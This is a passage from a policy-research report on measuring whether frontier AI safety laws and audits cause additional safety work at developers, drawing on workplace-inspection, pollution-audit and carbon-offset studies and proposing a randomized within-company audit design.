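The three laws are also very similar, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a core template. The amended New York act, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats a sentence from California's about developers "taking due care". A developer that complied with California's law in 2026 may therefore have little left to do when New York's starts in 2027. If researchers then found that New York's law had almost no effect, they would have measured the overlap between the two laws and learned little about what California's law caused.

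Staggered effective dates are more useful for duties that a company can perform separately in each place, such as filing reports, registering, or deciding where to release a model. But a law in one place can still change how a company performs these duties elsewhere. Suppose a developer takes 12 days to report incidents to California in 2026. In 2027 New York requires reports within 72 hours, and the developer starts sending every report to both states on the third day. New York's law has made reports to California 9 days faster, but a comparison of the two states in 2027 shows no difference in reporting time.

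The EU's two dates apply to the same companies, so researchers can only compare those companies before and after each date. A larger response in August 2026 than in August 2025 might suggest that developers respond more to penalties than to duties, but the later date came just after the Hugging Face attack, which could also explain the difference.

Companies that grow past the revenue threshold are a better source of staggered dates. A developer that first earns more than $500 million in 2028 qualifies on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty starts 90 days later, on 1 April. Researchers could compare it with a developer that qualifies a year later. Both would be growing fast, which makes them more alike than Alphabet and a start-up. But only a few companies will cross the threshold each year, and each will be able to predict its audit from its own accounts.

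### The triple difference

Researchers can also compare safety practices that a law requires with practices it doesn't require at the same company. A triple difference combines this with the usual comparisons between covered and uncovered companies and between the periods before and after the law takes effect. Suppose the percentages of required and unrequired safety practices that companies have in place change as follows after a law takes effect.

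| Change in percentage points | Required practices | Unrequired practices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | +30 | +15 | 15 |
| Uncovered companies | +10 | +8 | 2 |
| Difference | 20 | 7 | 13 |

At covered companies, required practices rose by 15 points more than unrequired ones. At uncovered companies they rose by only 2 points more. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these figures:

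(30 − 15) − (10 − 8) = 13 points

An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate would use only the required practices and give 30 − 10, or 20 points. But covered companies also improved faster on practices the law didn't require, by 7 points, which suggests that something else was raising their safety work. An incident that led a covered developer to improve everything equally would raise its figures for required and other practices by the same amount and cancel out. A fashion for the required practices that spread equally through the industry would also cancel out.

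The estimate still assumes that, without the law, the gap between required and unrequired practices would have widened equally at both groups of companies. This assumption can be wrong because legislators often choose practices that leading developers are already adopting. If required practices at covered companies would have risen 9 points more than unrequired ones without the law, rather than the assumed 2, the law's effect is 15 − 9, or 6 points.

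The law must also leave unrequired practices unchanged. The table shows three situations that would all produce an estimate of 13.

| What the law does to unrequired practices at covered companies | True effect on required practices | True effect on unrequired practices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +13 | 0 |
| Takes staff away from them | +8 | −5 |
| Improves them through shared tools and staff | +18 | +5 |

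If the law displaces other work, the triple difference includes the loss of that work as part of the gain. If half of all practices are required, the average effect across all practices is 1.5 points with displacement and 11.5 points with shared benefits. A researcher therefore needs the four changes and also records of where the staff for the required work came from.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index could be a starting point. Of its 37 indicators, 35 come from the previous edition, and the institute linked each assessment area to relevant provisions of the EU code and the three state laws. Researchers could use these links to sort the indicators into required and unrequired practices. However, the index's reviewers grade whole areas, not single indicators, and they saw the legal provisions while grading. Someone else would have to score each practice separately, preferably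 without knowing which ones the laws require.

### Signatories of the EU code

Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than others in the 2025 transparency index. This gives little reason to think the code caused the difference.

Companies chose whether to sign, and those that already disclosed more would give up less by signing. The index also covers only 13 companies, so one unusual company can create a gap. IBM scored 95, while the other twelve averaged about 36, so including IBM would raise the average of a group of seven by about 8 points. The timing is also unfavourable, because the researchers were already scoring companies in the summer of 2025, when the code's duties were just starting.

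Wan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to disclosures about how people use the models, such as usage policies. The code's safety chapter mainly concerns risk assessment, security and reports to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of those reports only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. The code could therefore have increased safety work that the index can't detect, and the gap may have nothing to do with the safety chapter.

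Changes over time don't settle the question either. Meta declined to sign, and its score fell more between 2024 and 2025 than those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which signed. But Mistral also signed, and its score fell even more, by 37 points.

### Fuller frameworks and weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

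The EU and California laws didn't cause developers to start publishing frameworks, unless developers anticipated them very early. In the collection Zhu assembled for his study of unannounced changes, all twelve developers with a framework had published a version by the end of February 2025, five months before the EU's compliance date and ten months before California's law took effect.

The laws may still have influenced later revisions. xAI published a new version on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, and eight of the nine material changes added or strengthened a commitment. The timing makes the law a likely cause of that revision. But xAI's next version, on 30 June 2026, weakened 24 commitments and added or strengthened 20. One change removed a numerical limit on how often the model could give dishonest answers in a test. The replacement text refers to acceptance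 criteria for "systemic risk", the EU's term. If xAI was rewriting the document to fit EU requirements, EU law may have helped replace a specific promise with a vaguer one.

Across all the revisions that Zhu traced, about 57% of material changes made before California's law started on 1 January 2026 weakened a commitment, compared with 41% of those made afterwards. Most of this drop comes from Meta's April 2026 revision, which added 57 commitments. Without Meta, the later figure is 52%. Different companies also revised their frameworks in the two periods, so the comparison can't support a claim about the law.

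The weakened pause pledges have at least two possible explanations. Developers may fear that competitors will overtake them, and several of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. The laws could also have discouraged strong promises by making them enforceable. METR notes that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework. Such a fine is small for these companies, but a public finding that a company had broken its safety promises could do more harm. California's law is a poor explanation for OpenAI's retreat, because OpenAI published its revised framework in April 2025, five months before the governor signed the law.

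None of the laws requires a pledge to pause unilaterally. The institute's findings are therefore consistent with laws strengthening the documents they require while voluntary promises weaken. They are also consistent with the laws having had no effect, in which case competition alone weakened the pledges. Neither finding measures staff time, so fuller frameworks could reflect more safety work or more work by lawyers.

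### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic first published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's law took effect. Zhu found that the framework's commitment to publish changes and justifications within thirty days of a material update follows the law's wording almost exactly.

The match with the law's thirty days is strong evidence that the law caused part of the text, because Anthropic could have chosen many other time limits. The document also promises a list of changes. California's law doesn't require one, but the EU code, which Anthropic has signed, asks for a changelog with each update. This promise may therefore also have a legal origin, although Zhu treats it as a voluntary step beyond the statute.

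The copied wording doesn't show that Anthropic tested its models more thoroughly or spent more on security. Some of the content was also not new, because Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework from its older Responsible Scaling Policy when it revised that policy in February 2026. A researcher who tracked only the older policy would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the commitments, while one who tracked only the compliance framework might credit the law with creating them.

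Matching details would be better evidence if they appeared in what developers do. METR reports that the EU code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. If access periods had varied widely and then clustered at twenty days, the code would be the obvious explanation. A month after EU enforcement began, SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, which suggests that access periods hadn't settled at twenty days everywhere.

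### Laws that codify existing practice

California's legislators described published frameworks in the act's findings as an "industry best practice" that major developers had adopted voluntarily, but added that not all developers report enough. A law that partly codifies existing practice should cause little new work at the leading developers and more at those that are behind.

The act lists ten topics that a framework must cover. Suppose a leading developer already covers nine and a weaker one covers three. If both comply, and neither would have added topics without the law, the law adds one topic at the leader and seven at the weaker company. A study of only the leader would suggest that the law had little effect. A study of both would find an average of four added topics, which describes neither company well.

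Supporters can reply that the leading developers might have cut back their voluntary work without the law. If competition would have led the top developer to drop three of its nine topics within two years, it would have covered only six in the second year, and the law's effect is four topics instead of one. A comparison with practice on the day the law started misses this benefit, because that baseline is right only if the voluntary work would have continued. The weakened pause pledges are a reason to doubt that it would have.

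This argument applies to some practices more than others, because California's law is more likely to preserve the existence of a framework than the strength of its content. A large developer can't withdraw its framework or remove one of the ten topics, but it can weaken the commitments in it if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in February 2026, when the law was already in force.

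Researchers can use a triple difference to test whether a law kept companies from cutting back on safety practices. Suppose that at companies the law covers, required practices don't change while unrequired ones fall by 15 points. At companies it doesn't cover, the same required practices fall by 5 points and the unrequired ones by 8. The gap between the two kinds of practice is 15 points at covered companies and 3 at uncovered ones, so the estimated effect is 12 points. A before-and-after comparison of required practices at covered companies would show no effect.

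The Illinois audit requirement, by contrast, goes beyond what leading developers already do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Most audits under the act from 2028 are therefore likely to be ones that would not otherwise have happened, though they may or may not lead to additional safety work. California considered a similar duty, and an analysis for the California State Assembly, apparently of an earlier draft of SB 53, describes a delay until 2030 to let the auditing industry grow.

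California's law could succeed on its own terms even if it caused little or no additional safety work. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation.

### Missing audit reports in New York City

Researchers need to know which companies a law covers before they can estimate what it changed. This is hard for New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

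For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports from 391 employers. The students found reports from 18. An employer without a report might have broken the law, but it might also have used no automated hiring tool, or used one in a way that the law doesn't cover. Based on the public record, the compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that published reports.

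The same uncertainty affects estimates of what the law caused. An employer might have stopped using a biased tool because an audit was coming, an effect of the law that would leave no report. Another might have kept the tool and given a manager slightly more say, so that the law no longer applied. Researchers who counted reports would treat both employers the same as one that had never used such a tool.

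Illinois should avoid some of this confusion. From January 2027, a year before the audits start, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there. If researchers can see who has filed, they will know which companies must be audited, and a missing report from one of them will mean it is late or has broken the law. A developer that wrongly considers itself below the thresholds will file neither a statement nor an audit report. Revenue is often public but the computing power used to train a model often isn't, so to find such developers, researchers would have to ask every developer with enough revenue how much it used. Asking every company was impractical with New York's employers, but it is feasible here because there are so few large developers.

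## What have studies in other industries found?

Workplace and pollution regulators oversee thousands of sites, and some have used lotteries to decide which to inspect. Researchers have used those lotteries to estimate how much inspections reduce injuries or pollution. A study of Indian wind farms more directly addresses work that companies already planned, by estimating how many subsidised projects they would have built without the subsidy.

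### Why random selection works

Suppose a regulator can inspect 500 of 1,000 factories, and each inspection prevents one injury a year. Without inspections, half of the factories would have 12 injuries each a year and the other half would have 6 each. If the regulator inspects the more dangerous half, those factories have 11 injuries each and the uninspected ones have 6, so a simple comparison suggests that inspections cause five injuries per factory a year. If a lottery picks the 500, both groups would average about 9 injuries per factory without inspections. With inspections, the inspected group averages about 8, and the difference of about one injury reflects the true effect.

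Observed difference = effect of inspection + difference that would have existed anyway

Choosing which factories to inspect by lottery makes the inspected and uninspected groups the same on average before inspections begin, even in ways that nobody can measure. If 40% of the factories already plan to replace a dangerous machine, about 40% of each group will replace it whether or not inspectors come. Subtracting one group's replacement rate from the other's removes this planned work, so researchers don't have to identify it or ask managers what they would have done without an inspection.

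A lottery still leaves chance differences between the groups, which shrink only as the number of sites grows. It also can't measure effects that reach both groups equally. If the possibility of an inspection makes all 1,000 factories safer, comparing the two groups won't show that benefit.

### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the uninspected ones. Both estimates are imprecise. The published confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted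 to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs.

The researchers found no evidence that inspections harmed the businesses. Levine (2012), in congressional testimony with the same title, gave a range of −0.5% to 5.8% for the effect on employment and −8.4% to 8.8% for sales. Inspections therefore probably caused few job losses, but the results don't rule out a moderate fall in sales.

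The source of the injury data matters because an inspection can change what a company writes down. Most earlier studies had used the injury logs that the law requires employers to keep, but inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones. Suppose a factory has 10 injuries a year and logs 6 of them. After an inspection it has 9 and logs them all. Logged injuries have risen by 50%, although actual injuries have fallen by 10%. Levine describes how reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator fined a few plants millions of dollars for poor records. The California study instead used workers' compensation claims, because inspections don't change the incentives to record those.

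CLEAR, a US Department of Labor initiative that reviews research, classed the study as nonexperimental and its causal evidence as "moderate", although Levine told Congress that the randomisation allowed his team to analyse the data like a clinical trial. The researchers knew which workplaces the lottery had chosen but not the full list it had drawn from, so they had to find comparable uninspected workplaces. Some of those may have been on the lottery's list too, because inspectors had some discretion over whether to visit. The two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections, which makes the result fairly credible, but it still depends on the assumption that those trends would have stayed parallel without the inspections.

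### The federal lottery

The same researchers later studied a federal programme for which they had the full lists of workplaces. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year and listed those with the highest injury rates. When a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly picked which ones the office would visit. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* put the study's cost at about $153,000, which was low because OSHA and other bodies already collected the data.

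Arnold Ventures, which helped to fund the study, reports that it covered 13,251 workplaces on the lists from 2001 to 2010. In the analysis planned in advance, workplaces chosen by the lottery averaged 3% fewer injuries that led to days off work over four years. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and in those the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, so Arnold Ventures called the findings "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The study found no significant effect on any business outcome.

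*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported a larger effect of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Much of the difference arises because OSHA later inspected many workplaces that the lottery had not chosen. By the end of the fourth year after the lottery year, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, so the lottery had changed whether a workplace was inspected in only about half of cases. In the appendix, Johnson and colleagues estimate that being chosen reduced serious injuries by about 3.5%. Dividing that by 0.5 gives a rough effect of 7% per inspection.

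The 95% confidence interval for that 3.5% runs from almost zero to about 7%, so even a lottery among thousands of workplaces left it uncertain whether inspections had a worthwhile effect. The researchers limited their own freedom to pick a favourable analysis by running 500 simulated lotteries before looking at the real results, then choosing the statistical model that most reliably found no effect when there was none. They revised their published plan several months later, partly because fewer unchosen workplaces were later inspected than they had expected.

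Unlike the California study, the federal one relied on injuries that employers reported to OSHA. After an inspection, an employer might report more injuries because it kept better records, or fewer because it wanted to avoid another visit. When Johnson and colleagues excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor records, the estimated effect of being chosen rose from 3.5% to 4.0%. Poor records therefore probably don't explain the result, though this check can't detect employers who hid injuries without getting caught.

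They also tested whether the threat of inspection alone improved safety. Workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within about two years than those just below it. Among workplaces that the lottery didn't choose, injuries were no lower just above the cutoff than just below it. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoffs usually changed each year, so employers could hardly have responded to the threat. AI developers negotiate the terms of voluntary audits and know years ahead when a legal duty starts, so anticipation could matter much more for them.

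### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. The experiment assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more.

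Audit reports under the ordinary system were very unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the researchers estimated it cost to take the samples properly. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

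Auditors working under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't be the only explanation for the improvement. The effect of each change is harder to determine because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately.

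The plants also polluted less. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the 0.21 estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The researchers think those readings were genuine because the plants had poor records and other high readings.

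Both groups of plants had audits, so the experiment shows the effect of making audits more reliable, not the effect of having audits at all. The regulator also had real power over polluters. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. Honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had punished the polluting plants.

### More inspections in Gujarat

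*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment that the same team ran at the same time. The regulator doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The 2014 working-paper version reported that the chosen plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. An evaluator who counted only inspections or citations would have judged the programme a success.

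The researchers attribute this to the extra inspections being assigned at random, whereas the regulator normally chose which plants to inspect. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to pollute most ten times a year. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In the American programme, Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most.

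Random audits of AI developers could similarly understate what well-targeted audits achieve. Auditors who found little to repair in randomly chosen systems might still find more in the systems they considered most dangerous. But both studies estimated the advantage of targeting with statistical models, and that advantage depends on having enough information to choose well. Even in Gujarat, where targeting helped, the regulator had poor information about pollution.

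### Indian wind farms and carbon offsets

Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations programme, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits, which companies in richer countries could buy to emit more themselves. If investors would have built a wind farm anyway, its credits allow extra emissions without any extra reduction. Applicants therefore had to show that their project would not be profitable enough to build without the credits, and an outside evaluator had to confirm this. But many applications relied on subjective arguments or left out the underlying data.

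Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, studied 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had approval to earn carbon credits. For each of these 476, they looked for a smaller, less windy farm, farther from a grid connection, that investors had built without credits in the same state and year. If investors built the worse project without credits, they would very probably have built the better one without them too.

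For example, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi in Gujarat received credits. In the same year, investors built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without credits, although it had less favourable wind and was three miles farther from the nearest substation. Calel and colleagues therefore count Jangi as a project that would very likely have gone ahead without credits.

Of the 476 farms approved for credits, 257 (54%) had an obviously worse match that was built without credits, which suggests they didn't need the support. These farms accounted for 52% of the approved credits. Both figures are minimum estimates, because investors might also have built some of the other 219 farms without credits. A lottery would have given fewer credits to projects that didn't need support than the approval process did.

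The method would give misleading results if the smaller farms had a hidden advantage, such as unusually cheap land. Calel and colleagues checked for this by comparing farms in the same village, with the same turbine manufacturer, or with the same type of developer. They conclude that a hidden advantage could overturn the result only if it correlated almost perfectly with the programme's decisions.

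Companies that apply for support may also differ from those that don't. According to VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), Chinese manufacturers that joined the same programme had forecast a 20% fall in their emissions, but their emissions rose by 49% over four years. At firms whose applications failed, emissions rose by 25%. In the economists' model, 70% of the rise at participating firms is due to fast-growing firms being more likely to join. AI developers that volunteer for audits may differ from others in the same way.

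### Do the same conditions hold for AI developers?

These studies could estimate effects because they had many similar sites, outcomes that someone outside the company measured or checked, and either selection by lottery or a rule for finding fair comparisons. The table compares these conditions with those at AI developers.

| Case | Sites or companies | Who measured the outcome | How researchers formed the comparison |
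|---|---|---|---|
| California inspections | 818 workplaces | Workers' compensation system | Lottery, then matching |
| Federal inspections | 13,251 workplaces | Employers, with random checks by OSHA | Lottery |
| Gujarat auditors | 473 plants | Mostly independent engineers | Lottery |
| Indian wind farms | 1,346 farms | Researchers, from databases and weather records | Fixed rules for matching |
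| Leading AI developers | Perhaps 5 to 8 | Mostly the developers | Voluntary agreements, or laws that cover every large developer |

The small number of AI developers is the hardest problem to solve. The federal study had about 16,000 observations, each a workplace on one year's list, and its standard error was still 1.7 percentage points. With 10 equally variable observations, the standard error would be about 40 times larger, or 68 percentage points. Leading AI developers also differ more from each other than factories in the same industry and region do. Researchers could get more observations by randomising audits within companies, for example across models or teams.

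The wind farm method needs fewer companies, because one good match is enough to draw a conclusion about a project. Suppose an audited developer builds a monitoring system, and an unaudited developer with less money, fewer users and a less capable model builds a similar one in the same quarter. The audited developer would probably have built its system anyway. This inference is less certain than it is for wind farms, because more wind always makes a wind farm more profitable, but there is no agreed list of what makes safety work attractive to a developer. The smaller company might have built its system to satisfy one important customer, or because it had read about its competitor's audit.

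AI developers also hold most of the data on their own safety work. Even the incident reports that California requires come from the developers, and an audit could change what they log, as inspections changed what factories logged. The Gujarat approach of repeating a random fifth of the auditors' measurements would be useful because outside engineers can rerun a test on a model without relying on the developer's account of the result. Staffing records can't be checked by repeating a test, but they can be compared with payroll.

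The inspection studies measured injuries and pollution rather than effort, so they can't show how many staff-months of safety work a visit caused. They also measured common events. In the federal study, workplaces that the lottery didn't choose averaged about 4.6 serious injuries a year, so researchers could detect small changes across thousands of sites. Catastrophic AI failures are too rare to study this way, and more common AI failures may have different causes from the catastrophic ones.

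Random selection may be easier to arrange than the current agreements suggest. OSHA's local offices used a lottery because they couldn't inspect every workplace on their lists, and AI auditors are scarce too. A lottery is a reasonable way to allocate limited capacity when nobody knows which audits would help most. But there would still be few developers to compare, and a lottery can't be used to choose among large developers in Illinois, where the law will require audits of all of them.

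The Gujarat finding about auditors' incentives is the most likely to apply to AI, because AI developers also choose many of their auditors and pay some of them. But the 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI, because some of Gujarat's auditors were probably inventing readings. Even auditors that refuse payment from developers, as METR does, depend on them for access.

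The offset study gives good reason to distrust claims of additionality that depend on applicants' own paperwork. More than half of the approved wind farms would very likely have been built anyway, even though each had passed an official check meant to exclude such projects. An AI developer's statement that an audit caused a new safety project could be just as wrong, even if an outside body had reviewed it.

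The 9% fall in injuries is a poor guide to the effect of AI audits. OSHA inspectors look for hazards described in detailed rules, while AI auditors often look for faults that nobody has described before. OSHA can also fine employers that break those rules, whereas most AI auditors can't order a repair. An AI audit could therefore have a larger effect than a workplace inspection if it uncovers a serious unknown fault, or no effect if the developer ignores the report.

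## How would a convincing study be designed?

Randomly choosing which companies to audit would not give a precise estimate, because there are too few leading AI developers. Randomly choosing which areas of safety work to audit within each company could give a much more precise one, because each developer works on many safety problems and auditors can't examine them all at once. The design below covers ten areas at each of six developers, or 60 in total.

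### Step one: a sealed plan

Before anyone knows what the audit will cover, each developer deposits its safety plan with a third party, such as a university or an accounting firm. The plan lists the safety work the developer intends to do over the next year, including each item's area, its expected staff-months and how firmly the developer has committed to it. The third party keeps the plan sealed until data collection ends.

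Anthropic already publishes part of such a plan. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates and a log of changes, and the company gives an unredacted copy to its board and all full-time employees. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these goals as non-binding. The public version doesn't give staff numbers or budgets for the goals, so outsiders can't tell which ones people are working on. A sealed plan would need to include both. Each level on the scale below also requires the records for the levels above it in the table.

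| Firmness | Record the developer must show | Label for later work that matches the item |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A description specific enough to recognise the work | Provisionally induced |
| Approved | A decision by a manager with authority over the work | Undecided |
| Budgeted | A reserve of staff time, computing power or money | Undecided |
| Staffed | The names of the people who will do it | Planned |
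| Dated | A start and finish date for those people | Planned, or acceleration if it starts early |

Work that matches no item is also provisionally induced, as are any staff-months beyond the number in the plan.

Approved and budgeted items might not have been completed without the audit, because companies complete only some of what they plan. An evaluator therefore has to use the developer's past completion rate to estimate how much would have been done anyway. Suppose the plan has ten budgeted items of 20 staff-months each, and the developer usually completes 60% of such items. The expected work without an audit is 120 staff-months. If the developer completes eight items after an audit, or 160 staff-months, the estimated induced work is 40 staff-months. The completion rate has to be applied to all ten items, including the two the developer dropped. An evaluator who applied it only to the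 eight completed items would expect 96 staff-months without the audit and overestimate the induced work at 64.

Comparing a developer's work with its earlier plan can't show on its own that an audit caused the difference. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards as well as its outside bounty hunters do. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it finished on 6 October, nearly three months early. Nine days later, it announced METR's employee-level access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). These dates alone don't establish that the evaluators sped up the work. Anthropic tested the system against bounties it had run from April to September, and it had warned in February that progress might be hard to predict. Work can finish early for reasons unrelated to audits, so the study also needs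 unaudited areas for comparison.

### Step two: a random draw of areas

Before the draw, the researchers and each developer divide the developer's safety work into ten areas. Three could be the areas that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends for outside scrutiny: monitoring internal AI agents, limiting what those agents can do, and checking whether models behave as intended. The others might be model weight security, safeguards against biological misuse, safeguards against cyberattacks, dangerous capability tests, child protection, training data checks, and incident response. The areas should be similar in size and share as few staff as possible.

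Once the developers have deposited their plans, a random draw picks five areas at each company. If the draw uses a public source of random numbers, such as the result of a later lottery, anyone can check that nobody chose the outcome. Auditors then examine the 30 selected areas and leave the other 30 until later. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) already proposes that auditors inside AI companies choose some of their audits at random to track trends. The draw here is instead meant to balance planned work between the two groups, as the inspection lotteries did.

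Company-wide causes of extra safety work, such as a lawsuit, also affect both groups. A cause that affects only one area is less of a threat than in a study of a single audit. If an incident leads every developer to rebuild its agent monitoring, there is a 1 in 64 chance that the draw had picked monitoring at all six companies.

If a company moves safety work from unaudited areas to audited ones, comparing the two makes the audits look more effective than they are. Suppose a company has ten areas, each with 20 staff-months of safety work in the half-year before the audit, for a total of 200. In the next half-year, the five audited areas have 28 each and the five unaudited areas have 17. Multiplying the difference of 11 by the five audited areas gives an estimated effect of 55 staff-months, but the company's total rose by only 25. The estimate is too high because it includes the 15 staff-months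 moved out of the unaudited areas twice, once as a gain in the audited areas and once as a loss in the others.

Measuring total safety effort shows whether a company moved work from unaudited areas to audited ones, but researchers still have to estimate what the total would have been without the audits. If the sealed plan projected 210 staff-months without audits and the company used 225, it added only 15. Payroll and project records can help show which staff moved between areas.

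Researchers can also test for displacement by varying how many areas they audit at each company. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes a randomised saturation design, in which researchers randomly assign each group a share of units to treat, then randomly pick the units. Auditors might examine two areas at each of three developers and eight at each of the other three. If the unaudited areas lose more staff at the developers with eight audited areas, the audits are probably displacing other work. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on displacement in labour markets.

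With three companies on each side, however, the test would detect only very large displacement. The uneven split also makes the margin of error in the main comparison 25% wider than if auditors examined five areas at every company. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (Viviano and Rudder, 2020) develops a related method for a limited number of large groups, which estimates the effect of a small change in the chance of treatment.

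Shared benefits, such as a tool built for the auditors that also helps in unaudited areas, cause the opposite error.

### Step three: random timing

Auditors examine the remaining five areas at each developer later, on random dates, so every area eventually gets an audit. This makes the lottery easier to defend, because it decides only which areas wait, and some would have to wait anyway. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that repeated reviews of the same high-intensity areas can seriously disrupt technical and safety teams.

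The length of the wait between the first and second rounds of audits affects what the study can measure. If the second round starts after three months, work that the audits brought forward by six months will look like new work. With a nine-month wait, developers will have done the same work in the unaudited areas on its original schedule, and the difference in cumulative effort will have disappeared. A longer wait would show more about lasting effects but leave some areas unexamined for longer. Once the second round is complete, no unaudited areas remain for comparison.

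Developers may also prepare the areas they know auditors will reach next. This would raise effort in the unaudited areas and make the audits look less effective. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option, and the study could keep each date secret until a few days beforehand. Some preparation would remain, because developers know auditors will eventually reach all ten areas. If that preparation raises effort equally in every area, comparing audited with unaudited areas can't detect it.

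### Step four: blind measurement

People who know which areas were audited may perceive more improvement in those areas. A separate team should therefore classify the work without knowing which areas were drawn for audit. It would receive each area's payroll and project records after someone else had removed any mention of the auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar practice among companies considering a merger, which use "clean teams" whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

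The researchers can test whether the team stayed blind by asking it at the end to guess which areas had audits. Random guesses would be right for about 30 of the 60 areas. If the team gets 45 right, the records revealed which areas were audited.

Blind classification can't correct for changes in how the developer keeps its records, for example if engineers log their hours more carefully in areas that auditors visit. Records that software creates automatically, such as those of code changes and computing use, are less likely to change in this way. The researchers should also register the main outcome and the analysis method before the draw. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar registration for audits, so that auditors can't choose their criteria after seeing the results.

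### The smallest detectable effect

For two groups of equal size, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is about

Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcome, n is the number of companies or areas in each group, and s√(2/n) is the standard error of the difference. An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 standard errors in total.

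A study comparing three audited companies with three unaudited ones could detect an effect no smaller than 2.8 × √(2/3), or about 2.3 standard deviations. The true minimum is nearer 3, because the formula assumes larger samples. Comparing 30 audited areas with 30 unaudited ones lowers the minimum to about 0.72 standard deviations. If effort per area has a standard deviation of 10 staff-months, that is an effect of about 7 staff-months per area.

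The figure of 0.72 treats the 60 areas as independent, but areas at the same company tend to move together because they share managers and a budget. Let ρ be the share of the variation in effort that comes from differences between companies. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, show that the variance of the estimate changes by a factor of about

Design effect = 1 + (S − 1)ρ

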